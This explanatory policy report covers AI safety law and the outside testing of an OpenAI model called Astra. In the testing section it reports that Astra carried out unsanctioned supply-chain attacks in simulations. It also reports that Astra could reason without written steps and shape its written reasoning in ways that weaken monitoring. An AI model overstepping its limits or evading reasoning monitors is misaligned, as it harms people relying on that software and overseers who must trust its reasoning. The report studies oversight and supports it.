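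California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

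The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking a promise in its own framework or making a misleading statement about risk, but not simply for promising too little. A developer might therefore reduce its legal risk by making its commitments vaguer, while graders want them to be more specific.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers didn't have to comply with it when Astra came out. Its requirements are similar to California's, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the 15 days California normally allows.

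OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the European and Californian rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains a separate document that describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it might argue that the promise was never part of the framework it published to comply with the law. A regulator could reply that OpenAI presents the two documents together as a description of its practices.

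Governments can also use powers outside these laws, as the US did when it issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. The order came three days after the model's release. Intervention after release can stop further misuse, but attackers keep any help they have already received.

### What outside testers could see

OpenAI gave several outside groups access to Astra before release. Each examined a different part of the problem.

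| Tester | What it examined | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biological abilities, and refusals with safeguards on | The reported refusal test used no purpose-built jailbreaks |
| Irregular | Cyber abilities | The tests had no public internet access and didn't measure the safeguards |
| AI Security Institute | Abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring | Little time, and no completed tests of Astra working as an agent |
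| Four private red-teaming firms | Jailbreaks, with information on which stage blocked each request | OpenAI doesn't publish the firms' names or hours |

None of these groups could judge the safeguards as a whole. To do that, a reviewer would need to see the Safeguards Report, the performance targets, all the test results and the records of how staff respond to alerts. OpenAI doesn't report giving any of the testers this access.

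OpenAI describes three kinds of work with outside experts: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and tests in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Reviews of methods come closest to an audit because the reviewers examine how OpenAI interprets its evidence. Even a good evaluation can't show whether OpenAI has given too much weight to one result or ignored another.

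The AI Security Institute's work on Astra shows how useful limited access can be. The institute found that Astra, working in a single step without written reasoning, could solve maths problems that would take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could make monitoring the model's written reasoning less reliable. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the first result.

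The testers also found that, in long cyber simulations, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the interface they used. An outside organisation that relied on those summaries to monitor the model could miss a lot. But the institute had too little time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and it made no claim about whether the model could evade monitors in practice.

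Some of the most relevant evidence came after the release. On 28 September, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. OpenAI had found that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions and made no attempts on the honeypot.

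Both sets of results could be right, because a model can behave well in one environment and badly in another. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Still, the institute's result concerns one of the two main routes to severe harm that OpenAI's safeguards had to block. If that result had been available on 2 September, the Safety Advisory Group would have had a strong reason to ask for more testing.

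The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. The simulations don't establish that, since OpenAI's production monitors might have stopped the attacks. Repeating the institute's test with those monitors running would be a sensible way to find out.

### Whether anyone outside can delay a release

The outside testers had no formal power under the framework to delay Astra, so a government tester that needed another month would have had to persuade OpenAI to wait. OpenAI works with third parties when it considers this warranted and suitable testing is available. It acknowledges that its agreements with the British institute and with CAISI in the United States are also voluntary. These agreements have produced useful work, including joint red-teaming of biological safeguards.

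Testers can put pressure on a company by publishing what they find. They have less influence if they depend on the company for future access or income. OpenAI's long relationship with its four private red-teaming firms helps them test its safeguards, but also gives them a reason to keep a valuable customer happy.

A small group of independent reviewers could read the full Safeguards Report in secure conditions and publish a conclusion without revealing dangerous details about weaknesses. They could state whether the company set its targets before testing, whether the evidence supported its claims and whether they would have approved the release. Financial auditors similarly examine confidential records and publish an opinion on the accounts, but they have agreed accounting standards to apply. Reviewers of AI safeguards would often have to decide for themselves what counts as sufficient, so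 two competent teams might disagree.

OpenAI has called on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. It also wants harmonised rules on transparency and accountability. These proposals are notable because OpenAI's own release process gives outsiders no veto, although large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

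A mandatory test would be much more useful if the law specified what testers receive and how long they have. If a company could meet the requirement by giving a government institute three days with an early version, the institute might find nothing and still appear to have approved the release. A better rule would give testers the final safeguards, the company's own results and enough time to adapt their attacks. It would also let the institute request an extension when it finds a serious problem.

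Letting a government delay a release also has drawbacks. Astra can help defenders find and repair flaws, so every week of delay leaves some of those flaws unrepaired. Officials might be too cautious because the public would blame them for an attack but not for a delayed repair, or they might use the power for political reasons. A time limit would reduce these problems. For example, the institute could impose one 30-day delay on its own authority but need a court or regulator to approve an extension. Thirty days is longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release.
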